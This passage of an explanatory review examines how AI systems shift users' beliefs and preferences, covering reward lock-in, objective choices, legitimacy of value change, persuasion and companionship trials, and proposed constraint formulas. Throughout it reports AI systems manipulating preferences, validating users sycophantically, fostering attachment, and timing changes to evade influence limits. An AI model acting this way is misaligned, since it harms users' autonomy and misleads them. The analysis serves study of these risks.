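Initial reward can keep Bob a conspiracy theorist, although counting people's first preferences seems to protect them. If the system learns his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance and no longer wants them, it will ignore his objections and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

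A therapy chatbot could do the same thing less obviously. If its designers learn a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even though he might have come to question them on his own.

Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in Overcooked, the cooking game used to test ESR. They imagine a player who comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A player who at first cares only about delivering soups would care equally about both tasks after putting a single onion in a pot. A robot that maximises the player's initial reward would therefore have a reason to keep them away from the onions, even when an extra onion would raise the team's score. An external-state measure would not need a term for θ to register this, because the robot blocks something the player could otherwise do. Such a measure would have more difficulty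 detecting a chatbot that achieved the same result by talking.

Lock-in might also arise when a system's objective doesn't refer to initial preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates users whose values change for four reasons, one of which is a personal AI assistant. The assistant's effect depends on how often people use it, how susceptible they are, and how closely it follows its model of their values. An assistant that closely follows an outdated model could hold someone to values they would otherwise have abandoned. The simulation also places each user in a group with its own norms, whereas Carroll and colleagues' examples involve one person and one system.

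Optimizing a person's initial reward can still change their preferences. Derek should become a poet by the standard of his initial ambition, so the system makes him one and changes his preferences in the process. He then gives his life a score of −10 at every step, but the system does not take these scores into account. Similar examples can be constructed in which the later self is arbitrarily unhappy.

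### Why a veto for everyone often permits only inaction

ParetoUD starts from the idea that a system should be an improvement on its own absence, whichever version of the person judges it. If EU_θ(π) is the total reward that the person would expect from policy π when judging with preferences θ, the requirement is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Of the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be made better for any version of the person without becoming worse for another.

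Over three steps, natural Bob gives inaction a score of 30 and lowers it by 110 each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so any exposure fails the test. Influenced Bob gives inaction −300 and constant exposure +300, but his scores can't rule out inaction, because the test compares every policy with inaction, which can't be worse than itself. This asymmetry explains why the criterion so often leads to inaction. In Diana's case, which has the same scores, her tired self has the veto.

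The veto also belongs to versions of the person who don't exist yet and whom only the system could create. If an assistant could turn a student into someone who despises learning, that possible student could veto the assistant's teaching the actual one.

Kanwal and Tran argue that the criterion reduces alignment to "triviality" unless designers add some standard for evaluating preference change. Their objection holds for Bob and Diana, but not in every case. Carroll and colleagues also describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either career. It reaches this result without comparing a cook's satisfaction with a teacher's, but it gives no basis for choosing between the two careers. Carroll and colleagues add that if every possible action fails the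 test, designers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

### Why adding θ to the state does not settle the matter

A natural suggestion is to include the person's preferences θ in the state, which would become the pair (s, θ), and to use a single reward function that depends on both. The model would then be an ordinary MDP, which standard methods could solve.

But the new reward function still has to assign a number to Bob's conversion. Natural Bob would assign it −100 and influenced Bob +100, and the transition starts with natural Bob and ends with influenced Bob. Using the preferences Bob has at the start of each step gives real-time reward, with the problems described above. Using any other Bob's preferences gives one of the other objectives. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express any chosen objective, if necessary by storing the whole history in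 the state, but someone has to choose the objective first.

The Bob and Diana examples have identical preference states, actions, transitions and scores, and differ only in their stories. Many people would side with the Bob who has not yet seen the conspiracy theories. In Diana's case, some would side with her later, energised self, while others would find the nudges paternalistic. If that Bob and the energised Diana are the right judges, no general rule based only on the problem's mathematical structure can be right about both.

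One reply is that the model must be incomplete, and should include whatever makes the two cases different, perhaps a fact about exercise or about the truth of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people, especially for a system that affects hobbies, travel plans and political loyalties at once.

### The young poet and the nobleman

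Carroll and colleagues took Derek's case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses whether people have reason to act on desires they no longer have. Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on still having them later from desires that are not. Someone who wants to go swimming this evening usually wants to only if they still feel like it then. But a young man who wants above all to be a poet may want this for his whole life, whatever he feels later. The question is whether he still has a reason to write if he loses all interest in poetry.

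It is hard to believe that he does. Yet people don't always think that a later change of mind cancels an earlier wish. Parfit also imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. Years later, he asks her to revoke it.

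His wife is in the position of Alice's assistant. Under initial reward she would refuse, and under real-time reward she would weigh his regrets as they arise, but neither takes account of which kind of desire he had. The person at the time should decide about the evening swim, but the young man explicitly wanted to bind his later self on the question of the land. A DR-MDP can represent this wish, because R_θ also scores actions taken when he has a different θ, but it can't determine how much authority the wish deserves. If such wishes had full authority, a person's choices at sixty would be controlled by what they wanted at twenty, and if they had none, people couldn't ask anyone to help them keep a resolution.

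### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, asks how a change in values happened rather than whether the new values are better. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, and *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, she argues that values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which ones occur. Designers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

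In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann argues that a change in someone's values is illegitimate to the extent that they can't determine it for themselves or can't correct its course, for instance by slowing or stopping it.

Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion until a recommender system starts recommending jazz videos, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not, while Finley's lies somewhere in between.

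This account can distinguish cases that the DR-MDP treats alike. Suppose two people in the corridor come to want only the library. One became curious about a book and kept going back, and the other listened to an assistant praise the library every day. Both end up with the same θ and the same open doors, but the first person directed the change. Ammann's criterion also explains what is wrong with lock-in, since the player whom the robot keeps away from the onions has lost the chance to discover a new interest.

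The account is hard to apply to the person with the assistant. They could have stopped listening on any day, so in one sense they could always correct the course. But if the praise worked, they no longer wanted to. A test of legitimacy would have to consider whether they could still have come to want to stop, which is much harder to observe than whether they were free to stop.

Some good changes can't be stopped halfway, and one reader compared them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. If the person, with full knowledge, would endorse such a change both now and later, the lack of an exit may not matter. Ammann saw merit in this argument but was reluctant to rely on what an idealised version of somebody would endorse, because nobody knows what that version would want, or whether there is only one. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes forbid good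 outcomes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out.

Education is another hard case, because young children don't direct most of the process that forms their values. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and says she still has to test it on parenting and education.

### Who or what is doing the influencing?

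Ammann also proposes a mechanism for illegitimate change. A system that predicts what people want can improve its predictions by learning more about those people or by making them easier to predict. For example, an assistant might narrow someone's tastes until they always order a burger and fries. She expects commercial pressure to encourage this.

A researcher who helped develop the natural-shifts objective disputed this in a comment, arguing that a system might just as well make people less predictable if they also became easier to please. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but may make the reader's later behaviour harder to predict. The commenter also objected to placing so much weight on companies' motives, because even a well-meaning company would have to specify which changes count as legitimate, and a system that plans ahead would exploit any mistakes in that specification.

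Ammann largely agreed, and acknowledged that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the economic setting. But she added that when an economy hands more and more decisions to AI, influence can be systematic even if no single system plans it. This matters for the definition based on inaction, because switching off one assistant might barely change how a person's preferences develop if a dozen others would push them the same way.

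The commenter recommended natural-shifts reward as a safeguard, arguing that judging a system by the preferences people would have had without it at least limits the harm. Derek's example shows that whether the harm is limited depends on which preferences we use to judge it. Without the system he would have stayed ambitious, so the system earns natural-shifts reward for making him a poet, however much he then dislikes it.

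### Change, noise and wishes about influence

Judging whether a change in preferences was legitimate requires first knowing that a change occurred. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines cases where people's answers to moral questions vary over time, and whether an AI system should follow the latest answers, the earlier ones or some combination. If people's later decisions reflect more settled views, the system should follow them. If people have stopped considering all the information in front of them, it might do better to follow the decisions they made when they were still considering all of it. As in Ammann's position, the history of a preference determines its weight. But the emphasis here is on how well people deliberated, and someone could deliberate carefully over information that an assistant had selected.

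The DR-MDP can't directly represent what people think about being influenced, because its reward functions score what happens in the world but not changes from one θ to another. For example, it can represent natural Bob's objection to seeing conspiracy theories, but not a separate objection to becoming a person who likes them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score such changes, which would give weight to what people want their future preferences to be.

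In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, some because they wanted to make their own decisions and others because they were worried about bias. Including these wishes in the model would let an assistant treat those users differently from someone who has asked for a strict personal trainer. However, the wish not to be influenced is itself part of θ. If an assistant talked people out of it, they would no longer object, so the designers would still have to decide whether the earlier refusal counts.

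## What do experiments and usage data show about these changes?

Bob, Derek and Diana are invented, so they can't show how much AI systems change real people. Researchers can record what real people do, what they say they believe and what they say they want. These records are indirect evidence about the belief state b and the preference state θ.

### After one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how far a short conversation can move someone's opinion. In three of its four experiments, 4,055 people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic, because ratings can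 drift even without an attempt to persuade.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
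| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead comes from a single experiment, while the others pool all three.

The debaters picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results did not improve significantly.

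The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. They resemble the unaware user in the vaccine model, who treats every reply as an impartial report. But the limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

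Agreement with a policy depends on both b and θ. Someone who comes to support a tax may have learned about its effects or come to care more about the people it helps. The importance of factual claims suggests that much of the change was in b, but the ratings don't separate changes in b from changes in θ.

Most of the change also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues publicly registered their plans for the four experiments before collecting data, but not for this follow-up. The follow-up suggests that one conversation has a small lasting effect, but it doesn't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

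The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each of 2,888 people talked to an AI system, a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, an AI that did not ask for donations. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

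The participants in all four experiments were paid volunteers, the persuaders were strangers to them, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. The results therefore show what these systems can do when told to persuade, which may differ from what an ordinary assistant does.

A short conversation can also affect whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI system or a human stranger. They then ignored the choice and randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text chat. The main analysis covers 944 people from two such experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6.

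Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This difference seems to come mainly from the conversations with humans. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and about 62% of the human group had wanted an AI partner beforehand, so the average preference barely changed after talking to an AI but moved about 17 points towards humans after talking to a stranger. This before-and-after comparison is rougher than the randomised one because the wording of the question changed slightly. The assignment was also not perfectly random, because people who waited more than three minutes for a human partner went to the AI group.

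Beliefs changed as well. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a human rated human partners 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, and people who talked to an AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher. Perhaps those who switched still wanted a sympathetic listener and had learned something about where to find one. In that case, their choice changed because their beliefs (b) changed, while their preferences (θ) stayed the same.

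Participants rated the AI above human partners only if they had chosen AI beforehand. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI. So people's earlier preferences influenced how they judged the help they got, and an assistant that learns from such ratings is partly learning preferences its users already had.

### After a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B as it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other cold and formal, then scaled it by a multiplier, λ, from −1 to +1. Positive values made warm replies more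 likely, negative values made cold ones more likely, and 0 left the model unchanged. At high values of λ, the replies included jokes, simulated emotions and claims of lived experience.

Telling the models in writing to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering them, but users can undo written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the behaviour of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

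Of the 2,028 UK adults who began the trial, 1,820 completed it. Each had a 5 to 10 minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to either emotional topics or UK policy debates, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

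| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Stable |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster at higher doses |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster at higher doses |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end, adjusting for answers at the start |

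Engagement, attachment and intention to seek companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because intense friendliness from a machine puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, so ordinary products were already closer to the peak than to either extreme.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in addiction the two can separate. They also separated here on average, as participants came to find the warm chatbot less engaging but grew sadder about parting from it. But for most individuals, liking and wanting moved together. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for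 every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fell into that last group. When the conversations were also emotional, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

The measure of wanting is fairly limited, since it is a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. To check it against behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups, and people said goodbye to warm and cold chatbots at similar rates on average.

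Beliefs about AI changed too. People who had used a warm chatbot rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious and have feelings. The second difference did not appear among people who had only one conversation. The warm chatbot did not measurably improve emotional or social health over the month, so people's growing wish for its company did not reflect a benefit these scales could detect.

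The trial's main weakness is that everyone in it used AI. The table compares a warm chatbot with a cold one, so we can't tell from it how a month without either would have affected people. Steering the chatbot to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from about 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects may come from agreement and flattery.

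Shi and colleagues ran their own 28-day study with OpenAI. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could name both AI and humans, so the figures don't add up to 100%.

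| Conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for starting preferences, people in the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end as people in the non-personal group, and a little over half the odds of choosing a human. Preferences barely moved among people who discussed non-personal topics, so daily use alone evidently wasn't enough to change them. The decline in choosing a human is more worrying than a change in attitudes to strangers would be, because "a human" could mean a friend or a therapist.

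However, the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after exclusions for missed tasks, low use and incomplete surveys. The personal group's preference for AI also started 11 points higher than the non-personal group's. Random assignment would rarely produce such a gap between groups of about 330 people, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. Adjusting for starting preferences only partly solves this problem.

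Shi and colleagues also found that the more often ChatGPT validated a person's feelings, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. This is only a correlation. Someone who is already warming to the chatbot may confide in it more and so receive more validation.

### In ordinary use

Participants in a trial talk to a chatbot because researchers ask them to. Sharma and colleagues instead analysed conversations that people had started for their own reasons. They call a person situationally disempowered if there is a gap between

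1. what the person believes and what is true,
2. the value judgements the person makes and what they actually value, or
3. what the person does and what they value.

A person is more disempowered when the gap is wider, and a conversation is disempowering if it widens any of the three gaps. The first concerns b and the second concerns θ, so the definition covers what external-state measures leave out. Taking advice or losing a skill isn't disempowering by itself. For example, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is no more disempowered under this definition.

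Researchers can rarely tell from a chat log what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, such as whether the user handed a moral judgement over to the AI. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small language model screened out those of little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For beliefs, a conversation was rated mild if Claude let a minor factual error stand, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion.

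Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates are much higher when moderate cases are included. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, as did about 5% of those on health and less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an overall average understates how common these patterns are in personal conversations.

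In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating counts as close enough when the human chose severe, so the rates are best read as rough magnitudes.

Beliefs were most often distorted when the AI validated what the user already thought, which is similar to the mechanism in the models of sycophantic chatbots. Outright fabrication was rare. Users typically sought confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most cases the potential for distortion grew over the conversation.

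Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and then wrote things like "it wasn't me." They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but this is very weak evidence that there were none, because a person whose values an assistant had thoroughly changed would see nothing to regret. Even most people who acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them.

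The same problem affects user ratings. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average on all three dimensions. Conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings were below average only for conversations with signs of actual distortion in value judgements or actions, probably because those signs included regret, which meant the users had noticed that something had gone wrong.

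Training a system on such ratings might accidentally reward disempowerment. To check this, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer and supplies the reward in training. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used the preference model to pick the best reply to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so it neither strongly encouraged such replies nor discouraged them.

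Logs like these can't show lasting change. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation on its own, so they don't know what the same people believed a week later. They also had no comparison group. Someone whose conspiracy theory grew more elaborate during a conversation might have developed it anyway, with the help of friends or a web forum.

### Can anyone estimate b and θ?

Suppose the person in the corridor stops visiting the workshop. They may believe it is locked, or they may have lost interest in it. If they weigh up rooms in the usual way, their choice depends on p · v, where p is how likely they think the door is to open and v is how much they want to be inside. The product is 5 if they doubt the door will open (p = 0.5, v = 10), and also 5 if they are sure it will open but have less desire to be inside (p = 1, v = 5). You could not tell these cases apart even with a perfect record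 of the person's movements. One way to separate them is to show the person that the door opens. If they start visiting more often, at least part of the change was in what they believed.

Researchers can ask about beliefs and preferences separately in surveys, but asking may alter the answers. Shi and colleagues asked for beliefs before choices in their later experiments, in case people adjusted their stated beliefs to justify a choice they had just made. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked participants whether they thought they were talking to an AI, because the question could have influenced later conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked people every week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over, which might prompt them to think of the chatbot as something to miss. Comparing groups that answer the same questions cancels out any effect the questions have on everyone equally,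 but not an effect that is stronger in attached users.

A more basic difficulty is that each person lives only one life. The effect of an assistant on person i is

θᵢ(with the assistant) − θᵢ(without it)

and nobody can observe both terms. A randomised trial gets around this by comparing groups, but it estimates only the average effect. If an assistant makes half its users more conservative and half more liberal by the same amount, the average is zero. The calculation behind the rule-discovery experiment describes just such a case, where each user ends up nearly certain of something while the average belief stays put. A trial of that chatbot would have to compare how spread out people's beliefs are, as well as the averages. The definition of influence against inaction would register the change, because it compares the probabilities of whole courses that θ could take.

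Estimating the departure from inaction also requires a group that the assistant leaves alone, but none of the trials randomly assigned people to have no conversation. Their comparison groups talked to another person or had a different kind of conversation with an AI. The table lists the comparison behind the clearest evidence for each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Clearest evidence | Comparison group | Latest measurement |
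|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Donations from a £1 bonus | A neutral chat with AI | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |
| Stated attitudes, which mix b and θ | Agreement with UK policies | A neutral chat with AI | 1.9 points left after a median of 10 months |
| Stated beliefs | Whether AI is conscious | A colder chatbot | End of the four weeks |
| Stated preferences | Whom to talk to about personal issues | Non-personal chats with AI | End of the four weeks |
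| Lasting values | No direct measurement | None | None |

Older work tries to estimate hidden preferences with a model. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past interactions, treating preferences as a hidden cause of what users choose. The model could then predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company released it. They suggested judging whether a change is acceptable by comparing it with how preferences would develop without interference. They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they had set themselves, so they could check its estimates in a way that would not be possible with real users.

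In later work on the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences should count when someone can predict how they will change. Tian and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues fitted models to real people's behaviour, but inferring beliefs from such models requires assuming that what people do or write reflects what they believe. Kirk, Shi, Hackenburg and their respective colleagues needed fewer such assumptions in their trials because they asked people directly and assigned them at random. However, their results provide little evidence about how an untested system would affect people.

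Lasting values remain the least studied part of θ. Sharma and colleagues describe values as principles that guide a person across many situations, so they are broader than a view on one policy or a choice of confidant. A month may also be too short to observe a change in them. If an assistant moved someone's answers by 0.05 points a day on a 100-point scale, they would shift 1.4 points in four weeks and 18 points in a year. Kirk and colleagues' comparisons had a margin of error of two to three points, so the four-week drift would probably go undetected in their trial. But a steady drift is only one possibility. In that trial, people's enjoyment of the warm chatbot declined within the month while their sadness at parting grew, so neither trend reliably predicts the effects of a year's use.

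## What would a measure that includes beliefs and preferences look like?

To limit a slow drift in people's values, we first have to decide how to measure it. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits on how it may change that person. They describe five limits and give formulas for four. The fifth, on empowerment, has no formula, so several versions of it are worth testing.

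### One model for the world and the person

The model moves the world state, the preferences and the beliefs forward together:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

P gives the probability of each combination of world, preferences and beliefs at the next step, given the present combination, the system's action a and the interaction structure m. Unlike the DR-MDP, this model separates beliefs from preferences and divides θ into layers. Suppose the woman who has to get to work on winter mornings has an assistant that offers her a taxi every day. She may come to think the roads are more dangerous than they are, or she may lose the wish to cycle. An accurate road report could correct her belief, which is part of b, but could not restore her wish to cycle, which is part of θ.

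Separating a from m helps identify what caused a change. If she takes whichever option the app lists first, the designers can fix the problem by changing the order. If the system learned in training that people rate it highly when it offers taxis, the cause is its policy, and a new layout may not fix it. Kanwal and Tran also want the system to predict how its framing affects people. But if the system chooses its wording based on those predictions, it controls part of m, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

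The system's aim is R\*, the person's true well-being over the whole course of events, τ. R\* includes both how well the person's life goes and how far it satisfies their preferences. Nobody can observe R\* directly, so the system estimates it from what the person says and does. A system that only maximised this estimate could raise it by changing the person, so the constraints rule out some policies no matter how high their estimated reward is.

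### Coherence and endorsement

The constraint on inner coherence limits how much a person's layers of preference conflict over time:

J_coh(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

Here s is the person's situation, which includes the world state and their beliefs about it, and γ is a discount factor. D_coh measures how much the layers differ in what they recommend doing, and ε_coh is the largest difference the designers will tolerate. D_coh could be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two layers assign the same probabilities to actions and one bit when no action has a nonzero probability in both.

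Suppose the woman's wish for warmth favours the taxi 90% of the time, while her sense of herself as a cyclist favours it 10% of the time. The divergence is about 0.53 bits. If the assistant helps her find warmer gloves and she starts to look forward to the ride, both layers favour the bicycle and the divergence can fall to zero. It can also fall to zero if the assistant persuades her that she was never much of a cyclist.

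Kanwal and Tran want lower layers to serve higher ones. They describe someone who works longer hours to support a family and so neglects it. They suggest revising the income goal, not the commitment to the family. But their formula counts only the conflict between layers, not which layer was revised to resolve it, so the person who came to love only the library could have a perfect score.

J_coh also includes conflict that the system didn't cause, even though Kanwal and Tran describe its limit, ε_coh, as the amount of disagreement a system may induce. Someone who has been torn between two careers for years might exceed the limit whatever the system does. Subtracting the conflict that would have occurred under a baseline policy would correct this.

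Reflective endorsement concerns whether the person approves of what happened when they look back on it:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

θ_T is the person's preference state at the end. D_refl is high if, by those preferences, some readily available change to the course of events would have been better. This constraint could catch an assistant whose users regret sending the messages it drafted. It would miss a thorough conversion, because the system helped to form the preferences that judge it. If Bob ends up as a conspiracy theorist who is glad of everything he saw, his D_refl is zero. Final reward, one of the eight objectives for the DR-MDP, has the same weakness.

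Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when the person looks back, and mention judging over a period of time instead. This would detect regret that comes and goes, but not a change completed before the period began.

### How far and how fast preferences may move

Bounded influence compares the person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with their preferences under a baseline policy, π₀. The gap at time t is

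Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where E is the average over everything that might happen and d is a measure of distance. The constraint sets two limits:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Kanwal and Tran intend B to limit the total change and δ_max to limit its speed, but a worked example shows that the formulas do something different. Suppose θ is a single number, such as how strongly someone prefers an AI confidant to a human one, and under the baseline policy it would stay at zero. Under π it rises by 0.05 a week for ten weeks. The gap is 0.05 after one week, 0.10 after two and 0.50 after ten, so the cumulative divergence is

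0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 0.05 × 55 = 2.75

The preference has moved by only 0.5, but the sum includes each gap once for every week it lasts. The table compares this drift with three other cases, using each week's average preference.

| What happens over ten weeks | Largest gap | Fastest weekly change | Cumulative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference rises by 0.05 every week | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
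| It jumps by 0.5 in week 1 and stays there | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| It stays at zero until week 10, then jumps by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| It rises by 0.05 a week for half the users and falls by 0.05 a week for the other half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because δ_max applies to the size of the gap, a limit of 0.5 permits both sudden jumps as well as the gradual rise. A designer who set it to 0.05, meaning 0.05 a week, would ban the gradual rise in the second week, when the gap reaches 0.10. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare the weekly changes themselves:

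d(E[θₜ − θₜ₋₁ | π], E[θₜ − θₜ₋₁ | π₀]) ≤ δ_max

This quantity is 0.05 in every week of the gradual rise and 0.5 in the week of a jump.

The cumulative limit also depends on timing. The jump in week 10 has a much smaller sum than the gradual rise, so a system could make a large change just before the measurement ends and add little to the total. But a lasting change eventually exceeds any fixed limit. If the gradual rise stops after ten weeks and the gap stays at 0.5, it adds another 0.5 every week, and the total passes a limit of 10 in week 25. Lasting influence therefore counts for more than influence that fades. This may be reasonable for propaganda, but it also penalises a lesson that someone remembers for life.

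In the last row of the table, the assistant pushes half its users to +0.5 and the other half to −0.5. The average stays at zero, so the constraint does not detect the change. Comparing the whole distribution of preferences under the two policies would reveal the split. One suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It reaches 0.5 in week ten. Kanwal and Tran list it as an option for d, but their formula applies d to average preference states.

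Even a comparison of distributions would miss an assistant that turned every conservative into a liberal and every liberal into a conservative, if there were equal numbers of each. Detecting this would require the person-by-person comparison that no trial can make.

The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational software. Suppose a tutor would have raised a pupil's interest in mathematics by 1. Software that raises it by 1.5 has a gap of 0.5, while software that does nothing has a gap of 1 and so counts as the larger influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention suits manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where the person is already on a harmful course.

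### Keeping beliefs accurate

Epistemic integrity requires that a system should not, on average, make people's factual errors worse:

E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ) for every belief that influences the person's preferences

ℰ measures how wrong a belief is. Kanwal and Tran restrict the constraint to factual errors, so it doesn't cover moral disagreement. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about education can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that these preferences change when the students learn the facts.

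One possible measure of error is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no fact can be calculated as the squared difference between 1 and the probability someone gives to the truth. If the person in the corridor is 95% sure that the workshop opens, their error is 0.05², or 0.0025. If the assistant's lie lowers their confidence to 5%, the error rises to 0.95², or about 0.90.

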